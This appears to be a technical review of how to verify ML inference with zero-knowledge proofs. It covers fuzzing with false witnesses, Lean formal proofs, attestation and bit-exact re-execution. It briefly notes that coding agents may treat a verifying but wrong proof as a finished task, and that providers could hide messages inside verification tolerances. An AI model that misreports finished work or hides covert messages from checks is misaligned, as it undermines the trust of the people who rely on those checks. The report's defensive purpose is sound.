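Changing random values in a witness rarely exposes a missing constraint, because the change usually violates some other constraint as well. LIEZZ combines two honest runs instead:

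1. It generates a small program and runs it on two inputs that give different outputs.
2. It takes the input from one run and the output from the other. In these programs the same input always gives the same output, so the combination must be false.
3. It fills in the intermediate values with a mixture from both runs, to keep as many constraints as possible satisfied.
4. It gives this false witness to the toolchain. If the toolchain accepts it, a constraint is missing or wrong.

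The two runs should differ as little as possible. Suppose a program uses x in a multiplication and in an addition, and the compiler omits the constraint for the multiplication. If LIEZZ changed x everywhere, the addition constraint would reject the false witness and hide the fault. LIEZZ therefore gives one use of x a separate input and changes only that input.

One of the Noir bugs shows why the mixture matters. Noir has a function that multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by a number. Multiplying by 0 gives the "point at infinity", the curve's equivalent of zero, which Noir marks with a flag. The test program returned 123 if the flag was on and 42 if it was off.

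| | Input | Point | Flag | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 1 | The fixed point | Off | 42 |
| Honest run | 0 | The point at infinity | On | 123 |
| False witness | 1 | The fixed point | On | 123 |

Noir constrained the point's coordinates but had no constraint linking them to the flag, so it accepted the false witness. To find this bug, LIEZZ had to combine the point from one run with the flag from the other.

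These are the seven bugs that affected soundness:

| Toolchain | Fault | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Circom | The prover reversed a sign when it translated constraints into another format | Yes |
| Corset | The compiler discarded some complex constraints | No |
| Corset | The compiler left out constraints after return statements | Yes |
| gnark | An elliptic-curve function lacked constraints on its helper values | Yes |
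| Noir | The back end weakened large constraints when translating them | Yes |
| Noir | The flag for the point at infinity was independent of the point | Yes |
| Noir | The compiler removed conversions between number types that the program needed | Yes |

Corset's developers told Watzinger and colleagues that the remaining bug was not a priority, because production systems don't use the affected part. Reporting the weakened constraints in Noir earned a $70,000 bounty. Developers also fixed four of the six bugs that didn't affect soundness.

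Most of the soundness bugs were missing constraints, but the Circom bug produced a wrong one. In a simplified version, a · b = c becomes a · b = −c. With a = 3 and b = 5, the circuit then rejects the correct value, 15, and accepts −15. This kind of bug is easier to notice because honest users who trigger it get errors.

Watzinger and colleagues also ran CIRCUZZ, an older program that tests only valid runs, for the same amount of time. It found none of the soundness failures that LIEZZ had exposed with false witnesses. LIEZZ can miss bugs that alter the program before a witness is produced, because even the supposedly honest runs are then wrong. The last Noir bug in the table was of this kind, and LIEZZ detected it only because the bug sometimes caused a crash.

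Finding a bug also depends heavily on luck. For each fixed bug, Watzinger and colleagues ran ten new searches of up to a week each, on one processor core. All ten found the weakened constraints in Noir, typically in under an hour and a half. Nine found the flag bug, typically after three days. Only one found the Corset bug with return statements, and none found the Circom sign error. A team that finds nothing in a week of searching can therefore be fairly confident that there are no common faults, but there may still be rare ones.

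### What the bugs imply for machine learning compilers

None of the four toolchains is a machine learning compiler, so the results can't be used to estimate how many bugs EZKL or JSTprove has, but they do show where to look for bugs. The gnark bug involved values that the prover computes outside the circuit and the constraints must then check. JSTprove's `unconstrained_` functions produce the same kind of values for range checks in every rescaled layer. Corset lost constraints while simplifying a circuit, and many machine learning compilers also rearrange or simplify circuits to speed up proving.

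A machine learning compiler can be easier to review than a compiler for a general language, which lets programmers combine its features in endless ways. JSTprove supports only 17 operators, so a reviewer could realistically study the constraints for all of them. Combinations of operators would still need testing, particularly where the compiler merges two layers, as JSTprove does when a ReLU reuses the binary digits from the previous step.

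LIEZZ's method should also work on neural networks, because a quantized model always gives the same output for the same input. A tester could run an image classifier on a cat and a dog, then combine the cat photo with the answer "dog" and a mixture of the intermediate values from both runs. Watzinger and colleagues had to modify gnark to extract the witness and supply a false one, and some machine learning tools would probably need similar changes.

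The number of tests is a bigger obstacle. The median successful search for the flag bug needed about 124,000 generated programs. JSTprove took 61 seconds to compile the smallest network in its image-size benchmarks, so compiling that network 124,000 times would take 87 days. A tester would have to use models with one or two layers and only a few values in each. These can expose a faulty template, but they may miss faults that appear only in large circuits, such as the one in Noir's translation of large constraints.

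### FlashProve's proofs in Lean

Unlike tests, a machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of errors, but only if its theorem describes the right system. FlashProve's team used Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

A Lean project consists of definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each proof follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A reader can then skip the proofs, but still has to read the theorems and definitions to find out what has been proved. This is useful for a protocol with about 2,000 sumchecks per inference, because the written argument could contain small mistakes in many places and few people would check every step by hand.

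The team also proved in Lean that its slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier has no such proof, but according to Pogorelec, it gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof.

The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on the tests, because a C++ program that accepted every file would agree with the Lean verifier on every valid proof. The informative tests use invalid proofs, especially ones with a single wrong value, and Pogorelec doesn't report how many of those there were. A customer with an important reply can avoid this uncertainty by running the slower Lean verifier, but still has to trust the software that runs Lean programs.

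The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean, and the code that people run, and the team doesn't promise that all three match. If the Lean protocol checked that the router picked the right expert but the C++ verifier skipped that check, the theorem would still be true of the Lean protocol, yet a provider could send tokens to the wrong experts and pass the C++ verifier. Someone has to compare the versions by hand, and the release includes an interactive visualizer to help.

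Anthropic's prover has no formal proof. This matters much less to customers than to a provider with secret weights. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including a malicious one, so a bug in Anthropic's prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. But the zero-knowledge theorem applies only to a prover that follows the protocol, and a buggy one might reuse random values and reveal information about the weights. Zero-knowledge also protects only the proof itself. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software making the proof can leak a secret model's architecture to other programs on the same machine.

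Sable's protocol, by comparison, has no machine-checked proof, and Solberg lists one as future work.

Song reports 28 Lean modules with 696 declarations for FlashProve-Next, covering the soundness of each round and runnable versions of the verifier. They contain no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and use only standard axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. These are good signs that the proofs are finished, but a finished proof can still be of a theorem that is too weak or about the wrong thing.

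This is a particular concern when an AI system writes the Lean code, as Claude did for much of FlashProve. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that Lean code is valuable evidence but that AI-generated code needs further tests first. It also mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself, so even the kernel is not beyond doubt.

### What "formally verified" meant for SP1

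SP1, from the company Succinct, shows how much a claim of formal verification can leave out. SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Its programs use RISC-V, an open standard that defines a processor's basic instructions. SP1 has a group of constraints, called a chip, for each kind of instruction, much as a machine learning compiler has a template for each kind of layer.

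In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the "correctness" of 62 instructions against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton (2026) reviewed that work for the Ethereum Foundation in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions.

The theorem for addition is typical. It covers one row of values in the addition chip. If the row satisfies the chip's constraints and its values match the machine's state beforehand, then the state afterwards is the one the RISC-V specification gives. This establishes soundness for a single step but not completeness, which would require that every correct addition can satisfy the constraints.

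The other 11 instructions had these problems:

| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| SLTI (a comparison) | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other |
| JALR (a jump) | An assumption excludes some valid programs |
| LUI, AUIPC and LD | No theorem |
| LB and LBU (loading one byte) | The proof depends on unfinished parts |
| LH, LHU, LW and LWU (loading two or four bytes) | The proof depends on unfinished parts, and the theorem describes loading one byte |

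The SLTI error came from copying and pasting. The theorem required the same value to be both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof, but the theorem applied to no possible row. The proof contained no `sorry`, so a search for unfinished proofs would have missed the problem. SP1's constraints for SLTI were correct, and Gunton reports that the intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was fixed.

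SP1's constraints for the JALR instruction had a bug. JALR adds two numbers and clears the last binary digit of the sum to get the address where the program should continue. If the sum is 1001, that address is 1000. SP1 skipped the clearing step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4. Since 1001 isn't, an honest prover couldn't prove a valid program. The Lean theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it was true but didn't cover the faulty case.

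A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the bug in SP1's JALR instruction. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, and the other failure involved an instruction that SP1 has never supported. Succinct fixed JALR in its next release. The bug could prevent a valid proof but couldn't help anyone forge one, and the verification effort had only set out to establish soundness. Still, a user who read "correctness" in the announcement would reasonably have expected JALR to work.

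Alex Hicks found the SLTI and loading errors afterwards with the help of an AI agent. The agent listed every theorem with its conclusion and assumptions, then judged whether each one was reasonable under the RISC-V specification. The same exercise would suit FlashProve, because Lean can't check whether a theorem describes the right behavior. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI-written proofs in general: as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification.

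Even 62 correct theorems would not have shown that SP1 as a whole was sound. Each theorem covered a single step, and the announcement listed several connecting parts as assumptions, including memory consistency and the links between chips. Similarly, a theorem about a ReLU template could show that the layer computes ReLU correctly, but not that it receives the previous layer's output.

There was also no record of which version of SP1 the constraints in Lean came from. Gunton recommends pinning the versions, rebuilding the proofs whenever the relevant code changes, and stating a few overall theorems instead of many small ones.

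By June 2026 a newer project, *SP1 Lean*, had closed many of these gaps. Its soundness proofs contain no unfinished parts, and it proves that the constraints in Lean exactly match those SP1's Rust code produces. It also proves results about how the steps of a program fit together. Some completeness proofs remain unfinished, and the project does not yet cover the virtual machine from end to end.

### Extending proofs to the code that runs

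Developers of machine learning tools can build on existing libraries. Lean's *ArkLib* page describes a library of machine-checked results about parts that many proof systems share, such as sumcheck, polynomial commitments and the Fiat–Shamir transform. *SP1 Lean* uses Clean, a companion library for writing and specifying circuits.

Many provers are written in Rust, and tools such as Aeneas and Hax can translate Rust code into Lean. A developer can then try to prove that the code matches ArkLib's specification. For a tool like JSTprove, which relies on sumcheck, such a proof could cover much of the back end. The front end would need its own specifications for operations such as rescaling and max pooling.

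Two results from late 2026 suggest that proofs about running code are becoming practical. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so they leave no gap between the protocol and the program. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the kernel checks. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, which people have to trust or review.

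Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A security property of a library may be much narrower than the soundness of a verifier, so the libsignal result is the closer precedent.

FlashProve's C++ verifier looks like a good candidate for this approach because it runs on an ordinary processor and the Lean verifier already specifies precisely what the C++ verifier should accept. The prover would be harder because it also runs on a GPU, whereas the libsignal proofs rely on a detailed model of one family of ordinary processors.

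Proving a general compiler correct would require showing that it produces a correct circuit for every model it accepts. It may be easier to check each circuit separately, as Xue and colleagues do with certificates for the constraints that their tool removes. A faulty circuit would then fail its check even if the compiler had bugs, and nobody would need to repeat the whole proof after each compiler update.

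### Which layers each method reaches

A tool is only as sound as its weakest layer, so evidence about one layer can't make up for a fault in another.

| Method | Protocol | Circuit | Compiler | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | If in scope | If in scope | If in scope, for one version | If in scope |
| LIEZZ | No | For the generated test programs | For the generated test programs | Only indirectly |
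| Certificates from Xue and colleagues | No | Shows that the smaller circuit accepts the same witnesses | Only the removal of constraints | No |
| FlashProve's Lean work | Yes | Only as defined in Lean | FlashProve has no general compiler | Proof for the Lean version, tests for the C++ version |
| *SP1 Lean* | No | Soundness for each kind of instruction | Shows that the Lean and Rust constraints match | No |
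| ArkLib | Yes, for the parts it covers | Through the companion library Clean | No | Possible for Rust code translated into Lean |

FlashProve has the strongest evidence about its protocol and its reference verifier. It also avoids the risk of a general compiler, because the team adapted it by hand to one model, Maverick. That adaptation is the place for an independent reviewer to start, since a wrong definition of one of Maverick's layers would carry through to every theorem about that layer.

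EZKL and JSTprove, by contrast, accept many models, so most of the risk lies in the compiler and its templates. The evidence on that layer is an audit for EZKL, whose listing includes no findings, and a set of derivations for JSTprove, which still did not cover convolution and max pooling in January 2026. A company that plans to use either tool where someone could profit from a forged proof should pay for a review of the operators in its own model and ask the reviewers to test those operators with false witnesses.

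## Who uses the tools and how easily

There appears to be no published user study of zkML tools among machine learning engineers without cryptographic training. The claim that such engineers can use these tools rests mostly on the design of the commands and on reports from researchers who have built with them. Studies of related groups, such as people who write circuits by hand, give some idea of where newcomers would struggle.

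### The argument from design

Gold and colleagues argue that JSTprove is easy to use because it hides the proof system behind a few commands. They call it "a usable zkML product for current engineering needs" but report no user tests.

Their argument is convincing for a first proof, since an engineer who can export a model to ONNX can probably copy the example commands and get a valid proof for a small image network. It is less convincing for the engineer's own model, which may require the harder decisions about operators, scales and memory described earlier.

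Good documentation would make the tools easier to use. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* reports that academic tools normally lack the documentation and examples that outsiders need to repeat their results, and it offers a shared collection of ready-to-run packages with example programs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK: Understanding zk-SNARKs* that researchers concentrate on new proof systems, while developers and users care more about toolchains, usability and compatibility.

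EZKL and JSTprove have much better documentation than a typical research prototype. For example, in EZKL's README, Zkonduit links to Trail of Bits' audit report and states that the audit covered version 21.0.0, so engineers can check whether they are using the audited version.

### Researchers who have used EZKL

*SeCTIS* (2024) describes a system that lets organizations share information about cyberattacks and uses EZKL for its proofs. "Learners" calibrate and compile the circuit, run the setup and put the verifier on a blockchain, while "validators" generate the witness and the proof. The project shows that people outside Zkonduit can complete the whole sequence, but its developers were security researchers, not ordinary machine learning engineers.

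*SeCTIS* compares EZKL with other tools using figures from EZKL's own repository. According to these figures, EZKL used 64% less memory than Orion, another zkML tool, and made proofs 2.9 times as fast. The paper also says that EZKL leaks nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. That holds only for values the developer has set to private, so even experienced users can describe the guarantee too broadly.

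Keršič and colleagues independently compared EZKL and Orion, including experiments that took models all the way to deployment. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites their work in a review of AI agents on blockchains. The comparison is better evidence about speed than a toolmaker's own figures, but a benchmark run by researchers can't show how often a newcomer would fail.

### Difficulties in related work

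*Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experienced users of programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif, which analyze the security of communication protocols. Even these users had trouble finding out why a run was slow or never finished. They also lacked a systematic way to check that their formal model matched the real protocol, and they asked for clearer explanations of results.

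A zkML compiler removes much of that work by building the formal description automatically. But its users face a similar problem when they need to confirm that the circuit represents the intended model.

Questions on programming sites are less informative. *When Contracts Meets Crypto* (2023) collected 27,264 questions about Ethereum and smart contracts from two such sites. Only 44 were about zero-knowledge proofs, compared with 656 about hashes and 415 about signatures. Few developers may have tried the proofs, and those who did may have asked for help elsewhere, so the low number doesn't show that the proofs were easy to use.

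### Automatic bug finders on real projects

An engineer who can't read a circuit might hope to check it with another program. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, tested six open-source programs that search Circom circuits for bugs. They gathered 70 real vulnerabilities from audits and public disclosures, then ran the programs on both the original projects and small circuits that isolated the faulty code.

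Together, the programs found 32 of the 70 bugs in the small circuits (45.7%) and 11 of 56 in the full projects (19.6%). The other 14 projects no longer compiled.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of project size because they cover different sets of bugs. Of the 56 bugs included in both tests, the programs found 20 (36%) in the small circuits and 11 (20%) in the full projects, which is still a large drop. They missed 31 of the 56 in both tests.

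| Cause of the bug | Found in small circuits | Found in full projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on inputs | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Program logic translated into the wrong constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value computed but never constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Faulty circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Arithmetic modulo the prime | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
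| Specification implemented wrongly | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming error | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Many runs ended without an answer. On the small circuits, the program CIVER found 20 bugs, the most Kolozyan and colleagues mention for any program, but it stopped with an error on 26 circuits and ran out of time on 14. Each run was limited to ten minutes, so an auditor who left the program running overnight might do better. Circomspect, a lighter program that examines the source code directly, never ran out of time but found only one bug.

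The experiment didn't measure false alarms, but Kolozyan and colleagues found that Circomspect and Ecne, another of the programs, often produced many in other use. An expert can dismiss a false alarm after reading the circuit, but a newcomer would have to ask someone else or ignore the warning.

Most zkML users couldn't run these six programs on their own circuits, because all six take Circom circuits, while EZKL builds on Halo2 and JSTprove uses ECC. A wider comparison in the same study includes two tools that handle Halo2, one of which isn't publicly available, and none made specifically for ECC.

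### What 48 practitioners said

Kolozyan and colleagues also invited 200 people who work on zero-knowledge systems, mostly through personal contacts, to take a survey. Of the 48 who replied, 36 were developers or researchers and 12 were auditors. Two-thirds of the developers had at least three years of experience, so the answers reflect the views of specialists. With only 12 auditors, one auditor's answer can change that group's result by eight percentage points or more.

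Most developers (79%) and auditors (83%) reported that they still reviewed code manually for security. Developers also used test suites (52%) and compared the outputs of different implementations (41%), while auditors relied more on AI tools (67%) and their own organizations' software (58%).

Most people in both groups found security tools helpful, but 57% of developers and 45% of auditors said the tools took a lot of effort to start using. Respondents also wanted clearer reports and more confidence that a tool had checked everything it was supposed to. Machine learning engineers will probably find the tools harder to adopt than these specialists did.

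The survey asked which kinds of bug are hard to detect by hand and which ones existing tools, including language models, cover adequately.

| Kind of bug | Hard to detect by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 78% |
| Constraints that don't match the intended meaning | 53% | 30% |
| Proof system | 60% | 15% |
| Fiat–Shamir | 44% | 25% |
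| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
| Integration with the rest of the system | 26% | 5% |

The 70% figure for under-constrained circuits looks optimistic compared with the results of the six programs. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey counted language models as tools and the 70 test bugs included other kinds of fault. Still, some practitioners may trust the available tools too much.

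Integration matters most for zkML users. A compiler generates the circuit, but they still write the application that receives the proof and must compare the proof's public input with the customer's data. Only 5% of respondents thought tools covered integration bugs adequately, although relatively few considered these bugs hard to detect by hand.

Both groups most wanted automated formal verification. Auditors also said that explaining a tool's guarantees and limits to clients often took a lot of effort. A company that sends zkML proofs to its customers should expect the same difficulty, since most customers will know less about cryptography than an auditor's clients do.

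### Coding agents as users

In the same survey, 85% of developers and 83% of auditors used language models interactively, and many reported large productivity gains. They trusted the models for ordinary application code and for confirming suspected bugs, but much less for finding faults in circuits or proof systems. Even so, more than 80% of each group expected AI auditing to outperform three-quarters of human security researchers within three years.

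*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Xue, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write circuits in Circom and Noir. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.1% on multiple-choice questions about the two languages, compared with 88.7% for a human expert. The models did far worse on 68 small programming tasks. In Noir, 40% of o4-mini's programs compiled and 32% were correct, so one in five that compiled was wrong.

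Xue, Ma and colleagues then built an agent called ZK-Coder around o3, another OpenAI model. It works in three stages:

1. The model writes the required constraints in a simple Python-like language.
2. The agent looks up verified code for each kind of constraint.
3. The model writes the circuit, compiles it, tests it on cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and repairs any errors.

The success rate rose from 20% to 88% in Circom and from 28% to 98% in Noir. Some of these successes may still contain faults, because the final tests caught only 86% of the errors the researchers planted in correct programs.

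*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that only 56 of 240 programs from three models compiled. Those models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, as are o3 and o4-mini. Newer models are much better programmers, as Claude's work on FlashProve shows, so neither set of scores is a good guide to what an agent can do today. But as models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be in programs that run, where they are harder to notice than a failure to compile.

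Neither experiment had an agent operate a zkML tool. Operating one should be easier than writing a circuit, because the agent mostly has to read documentation, run commands and respond to error messages. It could notice that EZKL has renamed a function, replace an unsupported operator or find settings that let the proving job fit in memory. For many engineers, an agent could remove most of the difficulty of getting a first proof.

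The main risk is that an agent will assume it has finished once the proof verifies. Several mistakes described earlier, such as accepting EZKL's default privacy settings or mistyping ZKTorch's input path, still produce a valid proof. An engineer who delegates the whole task may never open the settings file where the mistake is visible.

A simple precaution is to ask the agent for a proof that should fail. With EZKL, the agent could change the model's weights, generate a new proof with the same settings, and check it against the original verification key and the approved commitment. If the proof still passes, the setup doesn't tie the answer to the approved weights.

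### Systems in use and systems on paper

Most documented uses of zkML are demonstrations or plans, and many involve blockchains. Peng and colleagues found that early commercial adoption was concentrated in blockchain applications. This makes sense because a smart contract can check a short proof and act on it automatically, whereas running the model on the blockchain would usually cost far too much.

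| System | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RockyBot, from Modulus Labs | Trading on a blockchain using a model's predictions | Demonstration |
| Leela vs. the World, from Modulus Labs | Playing chess against a verified engine | Demonstration |
| EZKL | Risk models for decentralized finance | Reported as applied, without usage figures |
| SeCTIS | Sharing information about cyberattacks | Research system |
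| JSTprove | Applications in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity | Future aim |
| Jolt Atlas | Limits on purchases by AI agents | Proposed |
| FlashProve | Verifying replies from language models | Research prototype |

The strongest example of use is EZKL in decentralized finance, meaning lending and trading through smart contracts. Gold and colleagues mention it without saying how many proofs anyone makes or how much money depends on them. In March 2025, Balan and colleagues called EZKL the most mature open-source library of its kind but judged it to be still in early beta and not ready for production.

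According to its abstract, the JSTprove paper covers real-world use cases, but it describes no deployment and mentions only "eventual deployment in real-world applications". It also gives no figures for Inference Labs' own network. Even a large number of proofs would need explaining, because test runs and proofs for paying customers are very different evidence of demand.

The uses for Jolt Atlas are at an even earlier stage. *Jolt Atlas* points to a companion paper that outlines them, including guardrails for agents that buy things and checks on an agent's memory.

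A common standard could make proofs easier to use on Ethereum. *ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025) proposes a registry that gives each model an identifier tied to hashes of its weights, circuit and verification key, so an application could refer to the model without collecting those hashes separately. The proposal is still a draft, although Xia, Li and colleagues note that some draft Ethereum standards are already used in production.

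The evidence of use in regulated sectors is even weaker. Papers often mention hospitals and banks as possible users, but no system in the table is documented as running live at a regulated company. The credit audit in ZKMLOps, described earlier, involved no real bank or regulator.

A zkML tool that has only been used in demonstrations, such as protecting chess games, also hasn't had to withstand attackers who could steal a lot of money. Kolozyan and colleagues cite an attack that drained about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a zero-knowledge system for private transactions.

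The large AI providers don't sell proofs of inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed documentation from Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in September 2026 and found no zkML product at any of them. The review covered 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models, 15 of which already had some commercial technology behind them. Ansari rated zkML as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years from deployment, because proofs for the largest models took too much time and computation.

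FlashProve appeared less than two months later and makes that timetable look pessimistic. Ansari had said the existing demonstrations covered small models, whereas FlashProve works on a much larger one. But the finding about products still holds. Anthropic presents FlashProve as research progress with possible applications, and Pogorelec calls it a prototype. The tests used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so they don't let Anthropic's customers verify replies from Claude.

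### How to test whether the tools are usable

A useful test would be to give machine learning engineers with no cryptography training a tool, its documentation and a trained model. Each participant would have to convince another participant that an answer came from that model without revealing the weights. This would also test the verifier's side and show whether anyone sends the witness file along with the proof.

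The researchers should measure:

- **Completion rate:** how many participants produce a valid proof within a set time, and where the others get stuck.
- **Undetected mistakes:** how many of the valid proofs fail to establish the intended claim. The researchers could check this by trying to substitute other weights or inputs.
- **Understanding:** whether participants can say what the proof guarantees. For example, they could be asked whether it shows that the answer is true, or that the original floating-point model would have given the same answer.

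Comparing tools by completion rate alone could favor the more dangerous one. Suppose 95 of 100 engineers finish with one tool, but 40% of their proofs contain an undetected mistake. Then 38 engineers would wrongly trust their proofs. A second tool would be safer if it stopped every such mistake, even if only 60 engineers could finish with it.

The test would also need a fairly large group. If 20 participants finish and none makes an undetected mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 participants, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

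Half of the participants, chosen at random, should work with a coding agent. Agents would probably raise the completion rate, and the comparison would show whether they also increase the share of valid proofs that establish the wrong claim.

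## How proofs compare with trusted hardware and re-running the model

An accepted proof shows that a committed model produced an answer, without requiring the customer to see the weights or trust the provider's machines. A service that can relax one of those conditions has two options that take much less computation. In hardware attestation, a protected processor signs a statement identifying the software it ran. In re-execution, an auditor who has the weights reruns some requests and compares the results.

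### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Most phones have one, for example to protect face data. Server processors from Intel and AMD now have them too, and Nvidia made a version for its H100 GPUs generally available in June 2024. A typical request works like this:

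1. The provider loads the serving software and the model into the protected environment.
2. The processor hashes what it loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one.
4. The customer sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment, and the reply comes back the same way.

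The hash has to cover the weights as well as the code, or the provider could run the approved software with a different model.

Trusted hardware's main advantage over proofs is speed. Allen and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's hardware, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Attestation also works with the original floating-point model, so the engineer doesn't have to quantize it or replace unsupported operators.

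Attestation can also hide the prompt from the provider, which a proof of inference normally can't do because the prover needs the whole witness in readable form. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read, can hide both the prompt and the weights. But Allen and colleagues report that a leading system of this kind takes about five minutes per token on a 7-billion-parameter model.

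Companies such as Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud already offer attested inference in production.

### Whom attestation requires the customer to trust

The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid signatures for a fake environment. This wouldn't necessarily let the agency read data in genuine environments that are already running, but customers could end up sending their prompts to the fake one.

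The customer also has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine, because these environments mainly protect against hostile software. Intel's original design for personal computers checked the integrity of protected memory. Server designs dropped that check to protect terabytes of memory with little overhead. They also encrypt identical data identically, which an attack called TEE.Fail exploits by connecting a device to the wires between the processor and its memory.

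This is a serious weakness if the provider is the suspect and owns the machines. Attestation is more convincing when the provider rents the machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat. Some recent schemes also include evidence that the processor belongs to a particular registered machine in a secured data center.

Other attacks don't need physical access. In the ÆPIC Leak attack, a processor bug left old data in part of a register, which let malicious software extract secrets and forge attestations. Proof systems have also had serious faults, such as missing constraints and the weakness in the BN254 curve. However, outsiders can examine a public proof system, which they can't do with the inside of the manufacturer's chips or with its signing process.

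Neither method is enough against the strongest opponents. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms, including zkML, and rated none of them as adequate against a state-level organization that runs the model itself.

### Why re-running a model gave different results

Re-running the model needs no special hardware or cryptography, but exact comparisons used to fail because computers round floating-point numbers after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

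A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel. The software bases the split partly on how many requests it is processing together, so the same prompt can give slightly different numbers when the service is busier.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measures this effect on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Changing the batch size altered the values by up to about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers on a GPU. In one 8-bit format, the difference reached 0.03 because the software set its numeric scale from all the inputs in the batch.

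Tiny numerical differences can change a model's reply when its top options have nearly equal scores, so an auditor can feed the provider's reply back into the model and accept small differences in the scores. Allen and colleagues' TAO system sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on theoretical limits and measurements of real hardware.

However, a dishonest provider could use any tolerance to hide messages in the outputs or run extra computations, as Cankaya (2026) warns in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*.

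The quantized models that EZKL and JSTprove create don't have this problem, because their scales are fixed and adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order. Some hardware also avoids it. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) describes a small AI chip that gave identical embeddings across repeated runs and different batch sizes.

### Bit-exact verification

Cankaya found that ordinary GPU inference is usually repeatable if the auditor knows enough about the original run. The only true randomness came from atomic additions, in which a GPU adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. In these tests, they occurred only in certain code for models with integer weights. All other runs matched bit for bit when these conditions were the same:

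- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the provider served
- the way the provider divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of the software
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Software versions matter a lot, since switching between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed some intermediate values by 1% to 5%. But only the batch size changes constantly, so it is often the only extra number the provider has to record at each step. If a step mixes new prompts with replies in progress, the provider also has to record the type and length of each entry. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

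The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In tests with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it reproduced every value compared from a feed-forward block run on four types of GPU. It also matched all 71 million values compared in an attention block with 4,000 tokens.

The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, although several gave identical results when Cankaya reran them on GPUs. It also can't reproduce some proprietary Nvidia code, which newer GPUs occasionally use for short inputs.

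Cankaya argues that exact rounding can even reveal requests that a provider secretly added to a batch. This seems too optimistic for long prompts. In his tests, batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt processing above about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the usage data he cites has about 5,400. The added requests might still be detectable while the model generates its reply, but some changes in batch size made no difference there either.

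### The cost of deterministic serving

A provider can avoid recording batch sizes by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version from Thinking Machines Lab, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version used with its V4 models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the server generates tokens as usual and then recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape. The server releases only the tokens that match and goes back to correct the others.

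The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, don't always work as an auditor might expect. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them by counting how often the models' scores for the next token were identical. FA3 and Triton are different versions of the code for attention layers.

| Serving mode | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, generation against one pass | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, generation against one pass |
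|---|---|---|---|---|
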